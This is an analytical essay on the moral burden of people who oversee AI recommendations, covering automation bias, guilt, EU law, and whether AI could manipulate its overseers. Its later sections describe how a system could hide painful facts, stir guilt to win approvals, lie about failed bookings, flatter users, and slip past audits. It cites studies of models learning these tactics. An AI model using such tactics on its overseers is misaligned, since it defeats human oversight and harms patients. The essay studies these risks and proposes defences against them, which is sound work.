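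The researchers also warn designers against "pseudo-choices", which are alternatives that cannot solve the problem. An override is close to a pseudo-choice if the physician has no time to justify it in writing.

People with fewer options have less control, so they are sometimes right to feel less responsible. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people who read about a legal decision rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when AI played a small part and 3.87 when it played a large one. The scenarios described how much authority the human had, so the lower rating may simply reflect a correct reading of them.

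### Do decisions get worse?

People sometimes follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

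AI can have a similar effect on moral decisions. In the preprint *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again played drone operators, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not increase the effect. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, but they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when it gave bad advice. This fits poorly with the idea that people follow bad advice because they feel less responsible, although we can't tell from ratings made after a decision how responsible someone felt while making it.

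Dobos and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to operate a simulated remote weapon that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly affected whether the trainees decided correctly.

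The labels had plenty of room to help. If the published results come from a standard logit model, the chance of a correct decision in one set of clips was:

1 / (1 + e^−2.56) ≈ 93% when the stranger had a rifle

1 / (1 + e^0.88) ≈ 29% when the stranger had a camera

On these figures, the trainees usually shot the person who had the camera, and a correct label did not noticeably deter them. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored every label. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

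Training may matter too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to identify a military target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The 236 cadets from West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this but can't prove it, since people who choose a military career differ from the public in other ways.

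Knowing the moral stakes does not seem to be enough to make people careful. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in two simulations of drone warfare trusted an unreliable AI too much, even though the researchers had reminded them that children could die.

### Is guilt the missing link?

None of these experiments measured how guilty participants expected to feel. The closest test of guilt as the mechanism is *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, in which 128 adults considered whether to report a billing error. They were less willing to report it to an AI than to a person, and lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference. But the AI in that study was the other party to the transaction. For an overseer, the AI is an adviser, and approving a harmful recommendation wrongs a patient.

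Experiments with money come closer to the idea of a buffer. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in sharing money with another person gave significantly less. Generous people, who presumably find selfishness more uncomfortable, were more likely to involve the AI than selfish people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the dishonest act to AI.

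These results suggest that AI makes wrongdoing more comfortable for people who profit from it. The physician doesn't profit from choosing the wrong patient. She is more likely to be tempted to save time and effort, which could lead to automation bias without any change in guilt. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two explanations of this kind. People may use automated advice to avoid mental effort, or they may believe the machine is more reliable than it is.

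They also distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look at the evidence against a recommendation, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the recommendation anyway. Dr A, who dismissed the warning about the blood test without reading it, showed the weak form. Anticipating guilt could have made her read it. Anticipated guilt may be less effective against the strong form, because a physician who thinks the software knows better might expect to feel guiltier for overruling it than for following it.

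Researchers could test the whole claim by planting errors in a system's recommendations and promising a randomly chosen half of the overseers good support if anything went wrong. They would record how guilty each overseer expected to feel, how much of the evidence they opened and how many errors they caught. If overseers who were promised support expected to feel less guilty but caught just as many errors as the others, that would be evidence against the claim. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

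### Nurses who intend to override AI alerts

If moral discomfort makes people more willing to refuse, distressed staff should be more willing to reject software's output. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital whose AI tools scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for records. The nurses rated how likely they would be to override the AI in several scenarios, including one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk.

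After adjustment for other factors, nurses whose moral distress was one standard deviation higher scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the intention to override. The link with alert fatigue, the numbness that comes from seeing too many warnings, was stronger, at 0.32.

The survey measured intentions, not behaviour, and took all its measurements at one time. The questions about distress also covered feeling pressured to follow a system's recommendation against one's own judgment. A nurse who often disagreed with the software would probably score high on both measures, even if distress had no effect on what she did.

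Clej and colleagues divided the nurses into three groups by workload, wellbeing and team climate. They labelled the most burdened 32.2% resistant to AI and the least burdened 26.8% over-trusting. But the researchers had no records of which alerts were right, and the nurses labelled over-trusting scored highest on a questionnaire about balanced trust, so some of them may have trusted the software for good reasons. The study therefore doesn't show that nurses need some distress to stay critical.

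Overriding more often is not the same as overseeing better. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A calm overseer rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 3 of the right ones. An anxious overseer rejects 9 of the wrong ones but also 30 of the right ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation is c times as bad as rejecting a right one, the total harm is:

calm overseer: 4c + 3

anxious overseer: c + 30

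The two are equal when 3c = 27, so c = 9. The anxious overseer does better only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. This could be true of a drone strike, since a crew that holds fire may get another chance but can't undo killing a family. It is much less plausible for the physician, who has to give the bed to someone. If she rejects a correct ranking, it goes to the wrong patient.

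### Drone crews that held their fire

In Campo's 22 cases of crews stopping a strike, the crews already had authorisation to fire. According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, they believed that a strike was unwarranted or would cause too much collateral damage. These cases count against Grossman's generalisation about long-range killing. They also show that someone at the end of a chain of approvals can still act as a check on it.

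The reasons the crews gave can't show that emotion caused their restraint. Their training and the rules of war require them to consider those same reasons, and a competent pilot who felt nothing could have given them too. A crew that notices a child near the target may feel dread and decide not to fire, but the sight of the child could cause both the dread and the decision.

There is also no comparison group. To find out whether dread led crews to hold fire in the 22 cases, researchers would need to know how crews felt before similar strikes that went ahead. If crews felt just as much dread before those strikes, it can't explain why they held fire in the others. Crew members may remember their motives as nobler than they were. The cases also don't show that holding fire was always right, since a target who got away could have gone on to attack friendly troops.

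### When anticipated guilt distorts judgment

The prospect of guilt or blame can also make decisions worse. In defensive medicine, for example, physicians order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from blame or lawsuits, which can expose patients to procedures they don't need.

The regret formula of Tsalatsanis and colleagues shows how this leads to overtreatment. Suppose leaving a sick patient untreated is as harmful as treating a healthy one. A physician who rates the regret of either error at 30 has a treatment threshold of 1/(1 + 30/30), or 50%. If fear of missing a diagnosis raises the regret of omission to 90, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 90/30), or 25%. The physician now treats patients whose probability of disease is 30%. Out of 1,000 such patients, treatment helps 300 and harms 700, so reducing this physician's fear would improve care.

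Fear of blame could also make overseers approve too much. As Kahn and colleagues note, people tend to blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. Letting a ranking stand can feel like inaction, while overruling it is clearly the physician's own act. A physician who mainly fears blame might therefore approve a ranking she doubts, whereas one who fears failing a patient would have more reason to check it.

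People can judge badly even when they know lives are at stake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Cummings emphasises the poorly designed display, which did not show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work this out during combat and thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

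Exhaustion may also weaken judgment. In the Romanian survey, which scored nurses' intention to override alerts from 8 to 40, the average was 9.4 in the third with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 in the third with the most. Nurses with more alert fatigue also slept worse and had a heavier mental workload. A nurse who dismisses an alert because she is too tired to read it is not showing moral restraint, and if guilt keeps her awake, relieving it might make her a better overseer.

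The timing of relief matters too. Support in the morning can't make the physician careless about a decision she made the night before. It could affect her next decision if she comes to rely on it, but that risk is much less direct than the risk of hiding a patient's condition from her while she decides.

### Moral deskilling

Relieving overseers of moral weight could weaken their judgment over the years, even if it does no harm in the short term. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that people acquire moral skill through practice, much as they acquire other skills. Soldiers learn to use force ethically by repeatedly working out what a situation requires and acting on it. If machines take over these decisions, soldiers may lose the skill, or new recruits may never acquire it. Vallor sees this danger even when a human stays "on the loop", supervising a system that acts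 largely by itself.

Distress estimates could contribute to deskilling by concentrating practice in fewer people. Suppose four physicians share 40 difficult allocation decisions a year, ten each, until software starts sending all 40 to the physician with the lowest predicted distress. If she is ill when a difficult decision comes up a few years later, the hospital has to rely on a physician who is badly out of practice.

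Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she adds that technology could also help people regain or improve moral skills. Hovd (2023) disagrees with her about where the danger lies, arguing in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right character. In the hospital, for example, physicians might keep their consciences but lose the regular meetings where they argued about difficult cases.

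No study seems to have followed overseers for long enough to show whether they lose moral skill. Experiments that last a single session can't detect a loss that takes years. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 cadets over three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Some cadets changed their moral judgments after a recommendation, and most of these cadets changed them again after the opposite recommendation, often returning to their original view. This shows that advice can sway moral judgment, but it doesn't show that relying on advice weakens the ability to judge.

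Deskilling also comes from lack of practice, not lack of guilt. A physician who makes ten hard decisions a year and gets good support after each one still gets practice at making them.

### Keeping the overseer thinking

Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge better when they have to account for their decisions. Cummings describes a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants in flight simulations had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of both main kinds, following wrong advice and failing to act when the system gave no prompt, and performed better overall. The researchers changed how accountable participants were without needing to make them feel guilty. A hospital could therefore encourage careful checking and still help staff who are distressed.

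If the physician has to give a reason for overruling the ranking but not for approving it, the form encourages her to approve. Asking for a one-sentence reason in either case would remove that bias. *Don't blame me* suggests that she also needs at least two options she could realistically choose.

Software can also supply reasons for doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A "reflection machine" prompts users to examine their own reasoning, and a "defeater" is a piece of information that counts against the recommendation. The triage software might prompt the physician to say what would change her mind, or show that the second patient's blood test is missing. Tossell and colleagues similarly recommend showing competing values together, because the cadets were easily swayed when they saw one at a time. *Tempted to cheat?*, from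 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, recommends interfaces that make it harder for people to use the machine to avoid responsibility. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, proposes mandatory overrides for military systems and training for their users. These proposals have not been tested as remedies.

Prompts also have drawbacks. Each one takes time from a physician who may have only minutes, and if prompts appear with every ranking, she will learn to click through them, as Dr A did with the warnings. They might also increase her distress. If the software has shown her the best argument for the second patient, she can't tell herself afterwards that nobody could have known. The added distress may be justified if the prompt sometimes leads to a better decision, but a trial would have to measure both the errors that prompts prevent and the distress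 they cause.

Sharing a decision involves a similar trade-off. Cummings suggests that systems should require as few people as possible for a decision, because people feel less responsible in groups. Yet calling a colleague could help the physician notice a mistake and make the decision easier to live with. The hospital could encourage the call but leave the decision to one named physician, so that she gets advice and neither of them assumes the other has checked the ranking.

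## Could a system that models guilt manipulate its overseer?

Encouraging an overseer to think harder helps only if the software shows her the information she needs to think about. Software that scores options partly by how guilty she will feel can sometimes improve its score by showing her less of that information.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to reject them. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it fails or leads to a good decision.

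"Deliberately" is an awkward word for software. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead defines intentional influence by incentives. A system influences someone intentionally if it influences them and its objective gives it an incentive to do so. A hospital could therefore end up with manipulative software because a manager asked for it, or because training rewarded manipulation and nobody noticed.

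### Leaving out the painful detail

The system described earlier scores the harrowing option A and the gentler option B by subtracting w times the overseer's distress from the patient's benefit. Suppose most of the predicted distress over A comes from one line in the notes, which records that the patient told a nurse she was terrified of the treatment. The system could recommend A and leave that line out, an option we can call A*.

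| Option | Benefit to the patient | Distress to the overseer | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the full notes | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7.5 |
| A*, with the line left out | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |

The result holds for any positive weight w, not just 0.5. A* beats A by 5w, and it beats B by 2 whatever the weight. Using distress only to break ties wouldn't help either, because A and A* have the same benefit and the tie-break would choose A*.

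Setting the benefit at 10 assumes that hiding the line does not harm the patient. An overseer who had read it might have talked to the patient again or arranged sedation, and the formula has no term for the value of those actions.

She might also discover the omission later. Suppose this would raise her distress from 1 unit to 10, and that it has probability q. Her expected distress from A* is then 1 + 9q. At w = 0.5, A* scores lower than B only if this exceeds 5, which requires q to be above 4/9, or about 44%. A developer who included later distress in the score would therefore discourage concealment that is easy to discover but still reward concealment that nobody was likely to notice.

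### Raising guilt about refusing

Guilt can also push an overseer towards approval. Suppose software earns a point whenever a physician approves its recommendation. She expects to feel guilt of 5 out of 10 if she approves and 4 if she refuses, so she is inclined to refuse. The software then displays a note that the patient's children are in the waiting room. She now expects guilt of 6 if she refuses, so she approves.

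Even if the children are really there, the software manipulates her by selecting which facts to mention. It would have left the children out if mentioning them had made her more likely to refuse. A reviewer who checked only whether each statement was true would miss this.

### Deliberate misuse

A manager who wanted more approvals could ask for messages like this without any distress estimate. But the estimate would show the manager which physicians are most sensitive to guilt and which facts trouble them.

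Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested how Gemini 3 Pro behaves when its instructions include a hidden goal. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they told the model to pursue the goal using specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read cards with similarly one-sided information.

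The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it was able to change people's beliefs and behaviour. However, how often it used these tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a hospital could not measure the danger by counting suspicious phrases. The researchers had given the model a hidden goal in both groups that talked to it, so the experiments are weaker evidence about whether a model manipulates people without being told to.

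Better training objectives won't stop a manager who controls the system's instructions from using it to manipulate overseers. If the law allows the hospital to hold distress estimates at all, the hospital would have to restrict who can change the instructions, record every change and let someone outside management inspect the record.

### Manipulation that models learn from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of learned manipulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and users tended to give poor feedback if the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

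In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly if they did. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, which is close to option A*. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic, because the users always had a good experience after taking the harmful advice.

In a therapy setting, the models learned to identify users who rewarded harmful advice, even when only 2% of users did, and behaved properly with the rest. A distress estimate could similarly help a system identify which overseers are easiest to sway. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. Software meant to protect overseers could justify hiding a fact in the same way, and a reviewer might believe it.

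Later work found related problems in more ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared AI assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, rose by 57.8% on one benchmark, and evaluators became more satisfied. It rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two other benchmarks. Companies have also released models with related faults. *Position* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models overly flattering.

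*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a system that minimises guilt. The researchers trained a model to improve the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster was at fault.

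Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. Training raised this figure by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of training users who sought validation, and left it unchanged when none did. The trained model could still tell at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it was more likely to clear both. With the usual mix of training users, the share of blameless posters it cleared rose from 61% to between 67% and 78%.

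Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among posters who were in the wrong and had asked to be told so, the share that the model judged not at fault rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 among those who made no request. Standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change.

Software trained like this might reassure Dr A, who dismissed a warning without reading it, as readily as the blameless Dr B, even if Dr A asked for the truth.

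False reassurance can also affect what people do next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which people who received flattering advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who received more candid advice, by 28% in one experiment and 10% in the other. They also trusted the flattering model more. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. If hospital software behaved similarly, Dr A might be less inclined to speak to the dead patient's family.

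### Does guilt change what people do?

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, already appeal to guilt. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbye messages to each of six apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to an average of 37% of the messages, most often by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sent no manipulative replies. The audit could not show whether the companies had designed these replies or the models had learned them.

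De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent another 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they sent 0.9. They sent the most, 3.6, when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say.

Curiosity and anger, not guilt, explained these effects, and many people kept talking out of politeness while repeating that they wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to be weak in such a short relationship. A physician might use the same software for years, and her guilt would be about a patient, not a chatbot, so the result may underestimate the risk to her.

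Research on guilt appeals gives a better idea of how much guilt can do. A guilt appeal is a message meant to influence people by making them feel guilty, such as an advertisement about the victims of pollution. In *When guilt works*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28), and the effect on behaviour was 0.16.

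A shift of 0.16 standard deviations is small, but it could matter across many decisions. Suppose physicians would approve half of all borderline recommendations, and their inclination to approve follows a bell curve. The shift would raise their approval rate to about 56.4%. Over 1,000 such decisions, they would approve about 64 recommendations that they would otherwise have refused.

Messages that blamed the reader had an effect of only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for messages that just described the suffering. A system trained to win approvals might therefore learn to mention the children in the waiting room without accusing the physician. Messages also worked better when they suggested a way to make amends, and a system that needs the physician's signature can always present signing as that way. Only one study in the analysis involved a victim with a work relationship to the reader, and it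 found almost no effect (−0.03).

People may be easier to influence after they have actually done something wrong. Two earlier meta-analyses that Peng and colleagues discuss found correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 between wrongdoing and later complying with a request, although guilt may not be the reason. If guilt is part of the reason, Dr A might be unusually easy to pressure on her next shift.

### How persuasive is AI?

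Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. AI shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. When people could give some of a real £1 bonus to charity, talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

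AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people barely noticed when claims were false. When the researchers limited its messages to about the same length and speed as the debaters' own, AI did no better than coached debaters.

People who knew more about the issue were somewhat less susceptible, with AI leading human persuaders by 5.4 points among them and by 7.0 among those who knew less. The effects on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading would not help the physician's patients, because she has to decide within minutes.

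The participants in these experiments were online volunteers discussing policy or charity, with little personally at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI could influence the people who audit it, but they did not test this. No study seems to have shown an AI system manipulating professional overseers through guilt. The experiments make it plausible that a system could learn to do this and that some people would respond, but they don't estimate how often it would work on a trained clinician who knows the patient.

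### Keeping distress out of the training objective

The obvious precaution is never to reward a system for reducing its overseer's distress. If w is zero, A* has no advantage over A.

But distress can affect training indirectly. If physicians rate the software after each shift and give lower ratings when its recommendations upset them, a developer training on those ratings will reward concealment without calculating a distress score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training on human feedback may encourage a model to hide information or flatter people to get a good rating.

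Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the users' emotion score with a general rating of the conversation by another model, which did not see the emotion score or know what users privately wanted. When 50% of the training population were validation-seekers, the trained model still cleared more of the at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The share it cleared rose by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion score. The rating model could see how users reacted in the conversation, and those reactions probably let their wish for approval influence its ratings. A developer would therefore have to check every source of feedback for traces of distress, including approvals, complaints and satisfaction surveys.

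### Removing the incentive to act through guilt

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing how a system calculates its reward. They focus on parts of the world they call "delicate", which are easy to manipulate and where a good outcome is hard to specify. An overseer's guilt fits this description because a single sentence can change it and philosophers disagree about how much of it she should feel.

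Designing a path-specific objective starts with a diagram of cause and effect. If a route leads from the system's action, through the overseer's guilt, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to control her guilt. The objective removes that route by calculating the reward from the guilt she would have felt under some default action, whatever the system actually does.

They illustrate this with an agent that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, but only 1 point by a long path, because the ice cream melts. A person is blocking the short path, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

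A developer could apply the method to the two treatments in different ways. One is to assume the same distress, say 4 units, for every option. Another is to let distress vary with the treatment, but calculate it as if the overseer had read the full notes. At w = 0.5, the scores would be:

| How the system calculates distress | A | A* | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the overseer will feel it | 7 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
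| As 4 units for every option | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| As if she had read the full notes | 7 | 7 | 7.5 |

Under both path-specific versions, A* loses its advantage over A, but the two tie, so the system has no incentive to disclose the painful line either. If the software also has to keep its summaries short, it could still omit the line to save space.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of side effect. In their simulation of an article recommender, a path-specific objective slowed changes in users' tastes but did not stop them, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes a little. The method makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, which is hard to prove.

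It also requires a good causal model and at least partial observation of the state it protects. Both are doubtful for a physician's guilt. A system rewarded for approvals would be even harder to deal with, because relevant evidence can also make her feel guilty. The developer would have to separate the influence of the evidence from that of the guilt, and someone would have to decide where proper persuasion ends.

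### Influence that people later endorse

Asking overseers whether they mind the influence may not settle the matter, because the influence can change their answer. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

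Software could also soothe a physician's guilt. After a year of gentle reassurance, she might approve rankings that would once have troubled her, and tell the hospital that the software had done her good. She may be right if her old guilt was excessive, but if that guilt was what made her check the notes, her patients are worse off. The hospital can't tell which is true from her report alone.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change what people want. The objectives differ in whose judgment counts, such as the person's at the start, at each moment or at the end. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful. One, which resembles the approach of Farquhar and colleagues, judges results by the preferences people would have had without the system. It can still lead to unwanted influence, and it doesn't reward helping people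 improve on those preferences.

Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that considers only the physician's distress tonight will ignore the chance that she discovers an omission next month. A system that plans over years would account for that, but it would also have time to change how much she minds the omission.

The strictest of the eight objectives allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would consider it at least as good as having no system. Offering to call a colleague might pass this test, but gradually dulling the overseer's guilt would fail if her earlier self objected. However, people's earlier and later selves may disagree so much that the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

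### Separating welfare from recommendations

A hospital could avoid some of these difficulties by using two separate systems. One would rank the patients and display the evidence without access to any distress estimate. The other would estimate distress and offer support, but could not change the ranking, the wording or the order of the facts. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar division of roles among people, in which judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

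The welfare system could read a finished recommendation and offer the physician a colleague's help, but nothing it learned about her should reach the recommendation system. The developer would also have to keep that information out of the recommendation system's later training, because a record of which rankings upset physicians could teach the next version to hide the reasons for those rankings.

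Even a separate welfare system could mislead Dr A. If the hospital rewarded it for lowering guilt, it could tell her that she had done nothing wrong. Limiting it to a few fixed offers, such as a call, a break or a meeting in the morning, would give it little opportunity to do so. The hospital would also have to stop using distress to choose between equally good treatments, though the physician could still make that choice herself after seeing both.

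### Disclosure rules and audits

Hospitals could also have clinicians decide in advance what the software must show, such as each patient's prognosis, stated wishes and missing test results, in a fixed order whichever option it recommends. The line about the patient's fear would appear regardless of its effect on the overseer. Short, fixed entries would also rule out the long, rapid messages that gave AI its advantage over the debaters.

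No list can anticipate every relevant fact, and a long one would bury the important entries, as the trivial warnings did for Dr A. Auditors would therefore need to compare the software's records with what it displayed. They could also run the same case twice, once with the settings for a physician prone to guilt and once with the settings for one who is not. Any difference in the facts displayed would need an explanation.

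Averages could hide manipulation that affects only a few overseers. If software manipulated 2% of overseers, an audit of 50 chosen at random would have a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). An audit would need 149 overseers to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the auditors would still have to recognise the manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed their manipulative models, and that AI judges could miss the subtler cases.

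Training a system to pass audits also risks teaching it forms of manipulation that the audits miss. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that an AI judge considered harmful from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Similarly, triage software retrained until it passed an audit for omissions might display every required fact but put the painful ones where a tired physician is least likely to look.

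## May an employer collect and use estimates of guilt?

To audit its software for manipulation, the hospital would need records of how guilty the software predicted each physician would feel. In the European Union, the legality of these estimates depends largely on the data used to make them. Inferring guilt from a physician's heartbeat at work is almost always illegal. The hospital could probably predict guilt from her roster legally, but data protection law limits what it can do with the result.

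### Heartbeats, messages and rosters

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses such data to identify or infer emotions or intentions. According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban likewise covers only systems that use biometric data. The guidelines are not binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly.

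Guilt almost certainly counts as an emotion, because the Act's examples, which are not exhaustive, include shame and embarrassment. It is less clear whether the ban covers a forecast of guilt that the physician doesn't yet feel, since the guidelines don't discuss forecasts.

Heart-rate sensing is the easiest case to decide, because the European Commission counts heartbeats, brain activity and eye movements as biometric data. A wristband that inferred guilt from the physician's pulse would therefore need to qualify for one of two narrow exceptions. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices, but not general stress monitoring or software that detects burnout or depression at work. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, such as high stress in someone operating dangerous machinery.

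A hospital might justify estimating a physician's guilt by arguing that a distraught physician endangers patients. It would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work, and asking her how she is would be less intrusive. Even if the hospital showed this, it could not use the data for any other purpose.

Fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion. Under this ban, a fire service could therefore use sensors to detect whether a drone operator is tired, but not whether the operator feels guilty.

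Whether the ban applies to typed messages depends on what the software analyses. Suppose the physician writes to a colleague, "I keep thinking about the second patient." The ban covers software that infers guilt from her typing rhythm, which is biometric data, but not software that infers it from her words. The Commission's example of software outside the ban is a system that analyses the tone of an article, but the same reasoning seems to apply to private messages, which are much more intrusive to read.

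A prediction from rosters and case types uses no biometric data either. The guidelines don't mention rosters, but they place all non-biometric inference of emotions outside the ban. Hu and Li's model of nurses' distress, which uses facts such as night shifts and sleep quality, would also be outside it. The ban is a poor guide to the harm an estimate could do, because a manager who sees a score of 7 can pass the physician over for promotion whatever data produced the score.

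### Military crews and platform workers

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's consolidated text). An air force could therefore infer guilt from its drone crews' heartbeats without breaching the Act, though national law might still forbid it. The word "exclusively" matters for projects such as STEADFAST, which is developing drone swarms for both soldiers and emergency services, because the ban would apply if a fire service used the same system.

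Some content moderators have stronger protection than hospital staff. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data are biometric. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The proposal to give tired crowd workers easier tasks depends on tracking their mental state, so it may now be unlawful on platforms in the EU.

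### Human oversight and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, which are legal but subject to extra duties. The category includes systems for emergency patient triage, as Longo notes, and software that assigns tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. Exposure routing based on each person's predicted distress would therefore probably count as high-risk.

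Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Triage software that hid a patient's fear to spare the physician's feelings would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Under Article 26, employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". The Act does not specify whether this includes help with distress.

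*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged and added two unrelated bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
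| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

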